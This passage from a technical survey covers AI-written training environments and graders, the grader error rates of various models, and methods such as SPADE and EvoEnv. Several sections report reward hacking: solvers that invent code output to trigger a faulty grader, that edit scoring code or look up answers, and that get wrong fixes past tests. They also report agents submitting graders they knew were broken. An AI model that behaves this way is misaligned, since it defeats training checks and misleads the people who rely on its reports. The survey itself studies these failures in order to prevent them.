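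A grader that rejects everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so J is 0. Every rollout scores 0 however good the solver is, so GRPO makes no update. A grader that flips a coin also has a J of 0, but its scores vary, so each update pushes the solver in a random direction. If J is negative, the grader passes wrong work more often than correct work, and training makes the solver worse. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning Python. The model improved when J was positive, stayed level when J was 0 and got worse when J was negative.

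The same formula shows that an unreliable quality judge can rank datasets correctly and still be a poor filter for individual tasks. SWE-Universe's judge disagreed with people on about one task in five. Suppose a judge errs on 20% of good tasks and 20% of bad ones, and is applied to two datasets in which 10% and 30% of the tasks are bad. It flags 26% of the first and 38% of the second, so it correctly ranks the first as better. But 69% of the tasks it flags in the first dataset are good, so filtering that dataset with it would remove more good tasks than bad ones.

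### Random errors and errors a solver can learn to cause

The formula assumes that errors are random. If they are, Rad and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that, when J is positive, errors slow learning without changing its final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using short Python problems and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They picked groups of rollouts at random and reversed every test result in them. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score was within 0.01 of the 0.890 it reached with clean rewards, and with 30% it was about 0.02 lower. At 40% it dropped substantially.

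Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 30% of groups, the average update is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the correct one, so it still points the same way. Reversing individual rollouts did more harm, because it changes which rollouts look best within a group. At a 10% rate, reversing individual rollouts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. Plesner and colleagues work at Handshake, which sells training data and environments, so they have an interest in imperfect graders being good enough, but they warn that the losses could be larger given their statistical uncertainty.

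Real graders tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, and a solver can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and put deliberate faults in the grader. One version passed any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a sound grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

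The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum, but models that used "python" wrote some code and made up its output, so training rewarded inventing answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this as the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain the trigger. When that average is negative, training collapses if the trigger is common at the start, but a trigger that starts out rare tends to die out before the solver can exploit it.

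False rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the grader rejected every answer written in English. Almost no correct answer passed at first. The Qwen model then switched to Chinese and learned arithmetic almost as usual, but with a delay.

The grader's error rate before training poorly predicted how well training would go. A grader that passed any answer close enough to the right one stopped the models from improving beyond a certain point. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it covered only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the training results were worse, probably because the grader now pushed the models to over- or underestimate.

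Faults that arise naturally can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines gaps in an existing set of tests for short Python problems and finds that close to half of the reward leaked through those gaps went to code that really was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that the leak didn't grow over 800 training steps. A gap in one problem's tests is hard to exploit if the same trick doesn't work on other problems.

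*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training in which the model's own wrong answers replaced the correct answer keys. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. This kind of error matters for AI-built environments because a builder that writes its own keys may make the same mistakes as the solver, especially if the two are the same model.

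Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a solver can find and repeat a grading error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, most worked on mathematics, and none trained agents on long tasks with faulty graders. Exploiting a grader can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere, which a later section covers.

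### How well agents write graders

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates for graders written by 19 models. In each of its 222 tasks, an agent receives the instructions and environment that a solver would get, but no correct solution, and writes a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt. The tasks come from six existing benchmarks: 95 check which tools an agent called, 80 check the result of working in a simulated system such as a bank's database, and 47 check bug fixes.

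Yin and colleagues then run each grader on hidden attempts whose right verdict they know. There are 4,993 of these.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass |
| Valid alternatives, which change the presentation (840) or the method (504) | 1,344 | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or one wrong value | 2,629 | Fail |
| Attacks, such as a faked success message | 798 | Fail |

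The benchmark's score is the percentage of correct attempts the grader accepts plus the percentage of wrong attempts it rejects, minus 100. A grader that always gives the same verdict therefore scores 0. The score equals 100 × J if the grader always returns a verdict.

| Model | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
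| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.1% | 80.8% | 12.1% | 48.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 57.0% | 89.9% | 11.4% | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.6% | 85.1% | 9.9% | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7% | 79.8% | 8.0% | 40.5 |
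| Qwen3.7 Plus | 57.6% | 82.6% | 13.6% | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.5% | 82.7% | 4.6% | 35.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 45.0% | 84.8% | 12.3% | 29.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 41.1% | 85.7% | 10.5% | 26.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 6.8% | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 14.2 |
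| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

Every model's graders rejected wrong work more reliably than they accepted correct work. The gap was widest in simulated systems, where the graders accepted an average of 27.7% of correct attempts, compared with 40.2% for bug fixes and 79.2% for tool calls. A low rate of accepted attacks can therefore be misleading. In simulated systems, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of correct attempts.

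Most of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every attempt. In detailed records for nine of the models, such graders produced 87.9–96.0% of each model's false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 graders rejected every attempt.

This makes the problem easier to manage than it appears from the overall scores. A grader that rejects everything makes its task useless but doesn't teach the solver anything false, and testing it on one correct solution is enough to detect it. A builder that replays a repository's history can run this test with the programmer's fix, while one that writes a simulated shop from documents must first produce a correct solution. Graders that reject everything also count as zero in the average score, so discarding them would raise GPT-6 Astra's average in those runs from about 60 to between 85 and 91, but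 would remove about a third of the tasks.

### Why the agents didn't notice

Yin and colleagues read the code and logs of 16 faulty graders written by GPT-6 Astra and found that each enforced a condition the task didn't contain. In one banking task, the grader's list of tools a solver could use left out a permitted read-only query, so it rejected all nine correct attempts. In a shop task, another grader counted office items with a keyword list that left out headphones.

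The agents had tested their graders, but the tests couldn't reveal these faults. Eight of the 16 graders passed their agents' tests because every trial solution happened to satisfy the unjustified condition. For example, an agent checking a bug fix in Django, a web framework, tried only solutions that edited one particular file, so its tests didn't show that the grader rejected legitimate changes to certain other files. The other eight graders never accepted a complete correct solution. Those agents acknowledged this in their final messages but submitted the graders anyway.

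More reasoning didn't help. Setting GPT-6 Astra to high effort instead of low changed its score by +0.5 points in one agent framework and −1.3 in another. Each agent could execute code in the environment 20 times per task, for exploring and testing combined, and at high effort it used all 20 far more often. In one framework, this happened in 77 of 127 runs, up from 4 at low effort. Reserving some executions for a final test might have been more useful, though Yin and colleagues didn't try it.

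The framework mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, 12.2 points higher than in the common framework, while all four GPT models tested in Codex scored 4.1 to 26.6 points lower than in the common framework. The frameworks also used different reasoning settings, so these differences don't isolate the effect of their tools or instructions.

### Giving the builder better instructions

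Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to reduce these errors without changing the model. They added three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

- **A list of the evidence the grader will receive.** If a database can show whether something happened, the database decides, and a solver's claim in the conversation can't overrule it. If no evidence could show whether the solver met a requirement, the builder must mark it as unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.
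- **A library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations.** The agent looks up the few that apply, because a task description often leaves out obligations such as confirming a refund before making it.
- **Nine principles for writing graders.** For example, a grader should judge outcomes and leave the method open, each check should be as loose as it can be while still separating right from wrong, and a solver that only claims success must fail.

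In one scientific task, for example, the solver has to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The environment starts with a placeholder program that always answers with the centre of the plate. Plain OpenCode's grader checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas grader altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and checked the program's answers against them, so the placeholder failed.

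Zhang and colleagues used Cohen's κ to measure how well the graders' verdicts agreed with those of each benchmark's official grader. κ is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as a wrong one. All the agents ran the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven plain agents | Veritas |
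|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| Bug fixes | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Command-line work | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| Scientific computing | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas does much better than plain OpenCode on customer service, but its leads over the best rival are small. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and two runs of plain Claude Code on customer service differed by 0.083, more than any of these leads. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

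The principles mattered most. Without them, agreement on customer service fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode, because the agent used the extra information to write more checks, which rejected more correct work. An agent that knows more about a field can therefore write worse graders unless something stops it from turning everything it knows into a requirement.

### Generated graders are too strict, and official ones often too lenient

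Even with these additions, Veritas graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions for command-line work. They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of those with damaged output. These results match VerifierBench's, although the two teams share three members. In separate evidence from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model wrote tests to close loopholes in existing tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the known correct fix.

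When Zhang and colleagues audited official graders, they mostly found graders accepting work that should have failed. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with carefully hand-written tests, the correct solution still got full marks after they removed a section of it. On 23 airline tasks, a solver that did nothing got full marks. In another benchmark, a grader for a data-processing task accepted work that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer", because it compared only five totals.

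Part of the difference may come from how people write graders. A human author usually has a correct solution to run, which immediately exposes an overly strict test but not a missing check. The agents in both projects had no correct solution and tended to guess at requirements.

The pattern has exceptions. Zhang and colleagues note that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Programmers had written those tests with one particular fix in mind. The Veritas audit relied mostly on damaged solutions and simple variations of the reference solution, which expose lenient graders well but are less likely to expose strict ones. It also treated the official verdict as correct when scoring generated graders, so a generated grader would lose marks for rightly rejecting a bad solution that the official grader had accepted.

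### Agents checking their own work

A builder usually decides for itself when an environment is ready. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how far such a decision can be trusted, using ten agents on command-line tasks. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the environment as it was then, and ran the official grader on it to compare the agent's own check with the true result.

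The agents checked their solutions 99.53% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they caught. Of the solutions that passed an agent's own check, only 51.52% were correct.

That last figure is low, even though 90.25% of correct solutions passed, because most first solutions were wrong. If about 31% of them were correct, these detection rates would produce roughly the observed result, with wrong solutions making up about half of those that pass. When a builder works on hard environments, the same effect makes its own report of success weak evidence that an environment is valid.

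Checking still helped, as the agents' accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between their first complete solution and their last. Checking also improves with training. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the weaker model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. This raised the scores of three Qwen models by 9.74 to 16.85 points.

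### Testing a grader before training on it

Yin and colleagues needed reliable verdicts for VerifierBench, so they audited both the official graders and their own test attempts with a procedure called Verifier4Verifier. It has six checks:

1. **Replay.** Run the grader on every attempt and compare its verdict with the intended one.
2. **Repeatability.** Run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
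3. **Provenance.** Link each recorded verdict to the exact version of the attempt and the grader that produced it.
4. **Consistent labels.** If two attempts give the grader identical information, they can't have opposite right verdicts.
5. **Trivial graders.** The attempts must expose a grader that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing.** Change one check in the grader, for instance by deleting it. At least one attempt must then get a different verdict.

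People resolve disagreements in the first check by going back to the task's requirements. The audit removed 45 of the 267 original tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. The remaining tasks passed all six checks, with 1,410 different changes to the graders.

A builder with a new environment can use a similar sequence, adding alternative solutions and deliberate attacks. For the date library from the start of this reference, it would look like this:

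| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: run the grader in a fresh copy on attempts with known verdicts, beginning with the unfixed library | Crashes, misread test results, and graders that pass a solver for doing nothing | Any fault that the saved attempts don't touch |
| Repeatability: run the same attempts several times | Verdicts that depend on timing, the current date or random numbers | A grader that is wrong in the same way every time |
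| Reference solution: run the programmer's fix | Graders that reject everything, and tests that contradict the fix | Graders that accept only this fix, or accept anything |
| Alternative solutions: try fixes that use other functions or different error messages | Conditions that the task never set | Unjustified conditions that every alternative happens to meet |
| Mutation testing: break the fix in small ways, then remove checks from the grader | Missing checks, and saved attempts that can't tell a good grader from a bad one | Requirements that neither the checks nor the broken fixes involve |
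| Adversarial attempts: have an agent try to pass without fixing the leap-year bug | Hard-coded answers, edited tests and faked output | Tricks that this agent doesn't find but a later solver might |

The steps that take little effort come first, and the later ones depend on them. For example, if the grader's verdicts change at random, a changed verdict in mutation testing doesn't show that the mutation caused the change.

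Repeated runs of the grader can also correct random errors. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that if each run gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time, a majority vote of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). This bound is conservative, and it takes 83 runs to guarantee an error rate below 1%. The proof doesn't apply to repeated calls to a language model that share the same bias. Using different models may not solve this problem, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were worth about two independent votes.

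After the reference solution, alternative correct solutions are the most important test of a generated grader. Collecting more of them isn't enough, as the Django case showed. For each condition in the grader, the builder should check whether the task requires it and, if not, write a correct solution that violates it.

Mutation testing can find gaps in both the grader and the collection of attempts. If a broken fix still passes, the grader has a gap, which is how Zhang and colleagues found the faults in DeepSWE. The collection of attempts has a gap if a broken grader gives the same verdicts as the original. Neither test is likely to help if the builder completely overlooked a requirement, such as what the library should do with an invalid date.

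Deliberate attempts to fool a grader can expose loopholes that ordinary mistakes don't. A 2025 background page from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how models have altered scoring code, looked up benchmark answers online and read a repository's later history. NIST argues that a grader has to capture what its author intended, because a solver can exploit a loophole without breaking any explicit rule. Gupta and Joshi report that an agent got a fix known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single try, and on 28.5% with repeated tries. A builder that allows its attacker only one attempt will therefore miss many loopholes that a solver could find over thousands of rollouts.

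If a step leads to a repair, the builder has to start again from the first step. When a model made such repairs to try to block a known trick, the resulting tests rejected the correct fix in 61.9% of cases.

### Tests, rubrics and human audits

Programs that run the solver's work or compare its answer with a key take little compute and are hard to fool with persuasive wording. Their errors depend on what they check. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a program comparing answers accepted no wrong ones but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, mostly because of how the solver wrote them. Its J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same kind of answers accepted 33.6% of wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. Software tests are more likely than answer checkers to accept wrong work because they try only some inputs. They can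 also be superficial, like the text-searching scripts that SWE-Universe rejected.

The two methods can be combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a program that grades every answer and a small language model that rechecks the ones the program rejects. This helps when the program is too strict, but it can't catch wrong answers that the program accepts, because the model never sees them. According to Gupta and Joshi, adjusting the training for the errors found by rechecking improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the program alone. The model can also accept wrong answers, so it needs testing too.

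For work that a program can't check, such as medical advice or the experiments in Replica, a model usually marks each attempt against a rubric. The judge may apply a criterion wrongly, and the criterion itself may be wrong. In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the solver hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented this trend, but it only made the solver better at satisfying a flawed rubric. When other models compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

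Judges can also be inconsistent in ways a program isn't. Zhang and colleagues tested the model that grades MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, on 500 tasks. The model changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical input twice, even with its randomness set to zero. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by 5%, but it failed numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers 6% off on 40.

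A person can notice that a rubric or test checks for the wrong thing, but can review only a small sample. If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no mistakes, the true share of wrong passes is probably below 3%. A trick that appears in one of every 1,000 passes would show up in such a sample less than 10% of the time. It makes sense to concentrate on passes from tasks that the solver rarely solves, because GRPO gives them the most weight and they are the most likely to be wrong. Reviewers also miss mistakes. Of the 500 SWE-bench tasks that remained after the developers' review, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

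Audits also have to continue during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, because the strong model's mistakes were harder to spot. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its answers got worse. Auditing only some of the responses and using the results to correct the updates reversed the decline.

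## Training the builder to set useful tasks

Even if an environment runs without faults and has an accurate grader, the solver may learn nothing from it, because GRPO needs a mix of passes and fails within each group of rollouts. That mix can disappear as the solver improves. If the solver gets a task right 10% of the time, about 81% of groups of 16 rollouts contain both passes and fails. At a 99% success rate, only about 15% do. Li and colleagues add that data far beyond a model's ability often makes training unstable, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues report in *SCALER* that progress also slows when a few recurring patterns dominate the problems.

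Engineers can partly address this by making difficulty adjustable. *RLVE* describes 400 hand-built environments that adapt their difficulty to the solver during training, but each can vary only in ways its engineer built in. A builder that writes whole environments has more freedom, so its reward must favour tasks the solver can learn from.

### From mazes to programs

Before language models could write environments, researchers studied this problem in simple simulated worlds under the name unsupervised environment design. In this approach, a builder program generates training environments and adapts them to the solver. Rewarding the builder whenever the solver fails doesn't work, because the builder can make impossible tasks, such as mazes with the exit walled off. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which trains two solvers and rewards the builder for the difference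 between their scores. The builder is rewarded only for mazes that one solver can finish and the other can't yet, so it gets nothing for sealed mazes, which both fail, or easy ones, which both finish.

The difference is an estimate of regret, which is how far a solver's score falls short of the best it could have reached. PAIRED and its successors could change only a short list of features, such as the layout of a grid or the friction of the ground.

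Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, uses a single language model as both the proposer and the solver of short problems about code. The system runs the code to get the right answer. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's success rate falls. Each problem is one question with one answer, so the solver isn't trained to act over many steps.

### How SPADE rewards its builder

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, a paper from August 2026, apply the idea of regret to environments written as code. One language model is both builder and solver, with different instructions for each role. In the main version, the environments are text games, and each cycle goes like this:

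1. The builder receives a document sampled from 15,000 mathematics and science texts, along with earlier games that earned a high reward. It writes a new game as a Python program that can start a round, accept an action, and return an observation and a score.
2. A script starts the game and tries a few actions. If the game crashes, the builder tries again, up to five times.
3. In a separate step, the builder reads the game's code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may give the key idea but not the exact answer.
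4. The solver plays the game 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it.
5. The builder's reward depends on the difference between the two averages. The solver trains only on the plays without the hint, and both updates change the same weights.

The solver trains on each set of 24 games for four rounds before the builder replaces them. That makes 64 plays without the hint for every 16 with it, so measuring regret adds 25% to the number of rollouts.

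Suppose the builder writes a game about a pipeline with 200 valves, one of which leaks. A reading at any valve shows whether the leak is upstream or downstream, and the solver has 12 turns. The hint is to start in the middle and halve the range each time. Without the hint, the solver sometimes checks valves in order and runs out of turns.

The builder's reward combines two terms:

reward = 0.4 × regret term + 0.6 × difficulty term

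The regret term is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average without it. Negative values count as 0, and the training code divides the result by 0.15 and limits it to 1. The difficulty term is 1 if the solver wins 40% to 60% of its plays without the hint. Outside that band it falls in a straight line, reaching 0 at win rates of 15% and 85%. Five versions of the valve game would score as follows:

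| Version of the game | Wins without hint | Wins with hint | Regret term | Difficulty term | Builder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: only 5 valves | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable: 200 valves | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Impossible: a bug rejects the right valve | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of reach: 2,000 valves | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
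| Pure luck: 2 valves and no readings | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The game with 2,000 valves shows why regret alone isn't enough. The gap between the solver's scores with and without the hint is the largest possible, but the solver fails every play without the hint, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. One of the paper's examples, a game about optical fibre, had an average score of 0.00 without the hint and 1.00 with it. The difficulty term alone isn't enough either, because a game of luck, such as a coin toss, would satisfy it perfectly.

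Sixteen plays are also a small sample. In the game of luck, the hinted plays would beat the unhinted ones by more than 0.15 about 19% of the time by chance, and the builder would then receive the full regret score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that if the gap were the builder's whole reward, the two roles could settle only where the solver does as well without hints as with them in every valid environment. If a gap remained anywhere, the builder could get more reward by writing only that environment. The proof assumes that a hint always lifts the solver to its best possible score and that the solver can learn to do without a hint anything it can do with one. The first assumption failed in the runs with smaller models, where the solver did worse with hints than without them for long stretches. The proof also doesn't cover the difficulty term, which gives the builder a reason to keep looking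 for games that the solver wins half the time.

### What SPADE gained over fixed environments

The team trained three Qwen3 models and tested them on eight benchmarks covering competition mathematics, science questions, programming and logic puzzles. They compared SPADE with two fixed collections, one of games the same model had written before training and the other of RLVE's hand-built environments.

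| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Games written in advance | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over RLVE is 5.3 points for the largest model and under 2 points for the others. Like SPADE, RLVE adjusts its difficulty, which makes it a stronger baseline than a set of static problems. But RLVE lowered the largest model's score on the mathematics, science and programming tests by 2.4 points, which accounts for almost half of SPADE's lead on those tests.

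SPADE scored an average of 13.2 points higher than the untrained model on the four categories of puzzles, which most resemble its games, and 2.9 points higher on the other four benchmarks. It gained only about one point on competition mathematics. The score of 58.3 comes from the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, so it somewhat overstates the model's performance.

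In another version, the builder writes simulated tools with a database behind them, and a user makes three to five requests one at a time. Training on these environments raised the largest model's score from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and by 5.7 and 3.6 points on two similar benchmarks. The builder's instructions describe the same general format as the benchmarks, though Liu, Yu and colleagues showed it none of the benchmarks' tasks. They compared these results only with other teams' published scores and did not train a model on a fixed set of tool environments. The results therefore show that generated tool environments help, but not how much of the gain comes from adapting them.

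### Which parts mattered

For the game version, the team removed or replaced parts of the system and trained the largest model again.

| Training | Average on the eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| A different builder reward, without hints | 55.9 |
| Two types of skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
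| No training at all | 50.2 |
| No builder training and no memory | 40.5 |

Fixed games from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen, gave only about a third of SPADE's gain. The runs without documents or without memory did best at around step 111 of 400 and then got worse, while full SPADE did best at step 303.

SPADE differs from most earlier systems in that it trains the builder, but none of these runs removes only that training. The closest run also removed the memory and ended 9.7 points below the untrained model. An untrained builder probably does not explain all of that drop, because games that the same model wrote in advance raised the average by 1.2 points.

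The alternative reward does not require hinted plays. It rewards the builder for games on which the solver's average score is above or below its recent average for that type of skill. A game that the solver always wins can therefore receive the same reward as one it never wins. This reward still achieved about 70% of the full gain, so a rough reward may provide much of the benefit, as it did in the SSR experiments on planted bugs.

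The share of the builder's games that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% early in training to 31% near the end, when about two-thirds were still too easy or too hard. Early in training, 25% of the physics games included the formula the solver needed in their opening text, but only 5% did by the end. Later games also awarded more levels of partial credit. The instructions stayed the same and the documents showed no trend, so Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute these changes to the builder's training. Because the builder and solver share weights, the solver's training may also have contributed.

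### Documents from the web keep the games varied

A builder without outside material tends to repeat the same designs. Between steps 290 and 312, the run without documents produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing little except the layout. Over the same steps, full SPADE produced games about probability, volcanoes, blood disorders and radar.

To measure variety, the team converted each game's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a sample effectively contains. If 100 games were 25 copies each of four unrelated designs, the score would be 4, or 0.04 per game. The run without documents averaged 0.04 per game, while the run with documents averaged 0.68, equivalent to 68 different games in 100. The figure was 0.69 without the memory and 0.70 without the memory or the builder's training,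 so the variety came from the documents.

The measure compares what the games' text is about and doesn't account for the strategy needed to win. A game about a leaking pipeline and one about a faulty electrical cable could count as different even if the solver wins both by repeatedly halving the range where the fault could be.

SPADE gives the builder freshly sampled human documents, a practice known as corpus grounding. Whereas the methods in earlier sections used finished human work as the answer key, SPADE takes only the subject of a game from the document, and the builder writes the rules, the answer and the grader. One early game, based on a web post by someone whose grandfather had co-signed a car loan, was a family dispute over who owned the car. A later game turned a textbook problem about heating a gas into a laboratory that the solver operates step by step.

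### What SPADE's checks let through

The automatic check for games confirms only that a program starts and runs for a few actions without crashing. About 85% of the programs ran exactly as the builder wrote them, and an automatic repair step fixed common formatting errors in others. A game with a wrong answer key can pass this check, but the builder gets no reward for it if hints don't help the solver, so the reward partly serves as validation.

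The reward gives no such protection against a grader that accepts wrong answers, because both of its terms depend on scores from the builder's own grader. If that grader passes half of the solver's wrong answers, the game can appear to have the ideal difficulty.

The tool environments go through two more checks. A program tests each success condition on the starting database, and a language model looks for requests that no tool can satisfy. The builder's instructions also describe faults to avoid, which give a good idea of what goes wrong:

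- The success condition is already true before the solver does anything.
- The condition looks for a piece of text in a list of records, so it can never be true.
- The solver has to meet a date threshold that neither the request nor any tool reveals.
- The refund tool looks up a refund number that no other tool ever stores.

Some faults still get through. In one published example, a bank customer asks to pay an invoice from a particular account. Liu, Yu and colleagues note that success conditions don't always check details like that, so a solver could use the wrong account and still pass.

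The builder can also earn reward without teaching anything by giving away hidden information in the hint. Suppose a game hides an arbitrary four-digit code and the hint reveals most of the digits. The solver does much better with the hint but has no skill to learn, because the next code will be different. The instructions forbid hints that state the exact answer, yet the hint for the optical-fibre game revealed almost all of the winning pattern of measurements. The difficulty term limits this trick, because the solver must also win about half its plays without the hint.

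The team found no drift towards trivial programs, the simplest way to game the training. The games stayed at about 320 lines of code with 13 hidden variables, and a language model judged 97% or more of them well-posed throughout. But that check might not reveal a lenient grader.

According to the paper, the builder also can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. An environment that needs thousands of lines of code, such as a copy of a large business application, is far more complex than the games in these experiments.

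### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

SPADE has to keep measuring where the solver's limits are. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) instead looks for tasks that stay harder to solve than to check. Its method, EvoEnv, also uses one model as builder and solver. Starting from ten example environments, the model writes Python programs that generate problems, calculate reference answers and score responses.

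Some tasks, such as counting the routes through a large grid with blocked squares, are easy to program but hard to work out in words. The builder writes one short program that can produce any number of problems with correct answers. The solver has to find each answer by reasoning, and one mistake makes it wrong.

Other tasks are hard to solve by any method but easy to check. For instance, the program could choose 30 numbers, add up 12 of them, and give the solver only the 30 numbers and the total. The solver must then find a selection that adds up to that total. There are over a billion possible selections, but checking an answer only requires adding up the selected numbers. The program never has to search for a solution because it chose one at the start. When the solver improves, the program can use 40 numbers instead of 30.

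The first type of gap exists only if the solver can't run code. A solver with a Python interpreter could write the same route-counting program as the builder and get the answer immediately. The number-selection problem would still be hard for that solver, at least for large enough sets.

EvoEnv accepts an environment only after testing its code, having the model itself review it, checking its difficulty and comparing it with existing environments. It aims for tasks the solver gets right about 30% of the time. According to the SPADE paper, EvoEnv raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average on eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks from 72.4 to 74.8. Shi and colleagues report that training the same model on fixed public data, or on fixed hand-built environments, lowered its average. The model was already strong for its size, so it may have had little left to learn from the fixed tasks.

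The approach gives the builder a reliable answer key, but it suits algorithmic problems best. The environments also require only a single answer, so they don't train a solver to use tools or recover from its mistakes.

### Changing the settings of an existing generator

A builder that only adjusts settings can't break the grader. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, the model being trained chooses the settings of a puzzle generator that people wrote. In each puzzle, several characters must cross a grid without falling into holes or bumping into each other. For each of eight grid sizes, the model decides how many of the 4,000 training puzzles to use, how many holes they contain, and how many require a character to wait. After each training round, it sees a breakdown of its failures and picks new settings.

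Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles with two characters and tested it on puzzles with more.

| Who chose the settings | Valid solutions, 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
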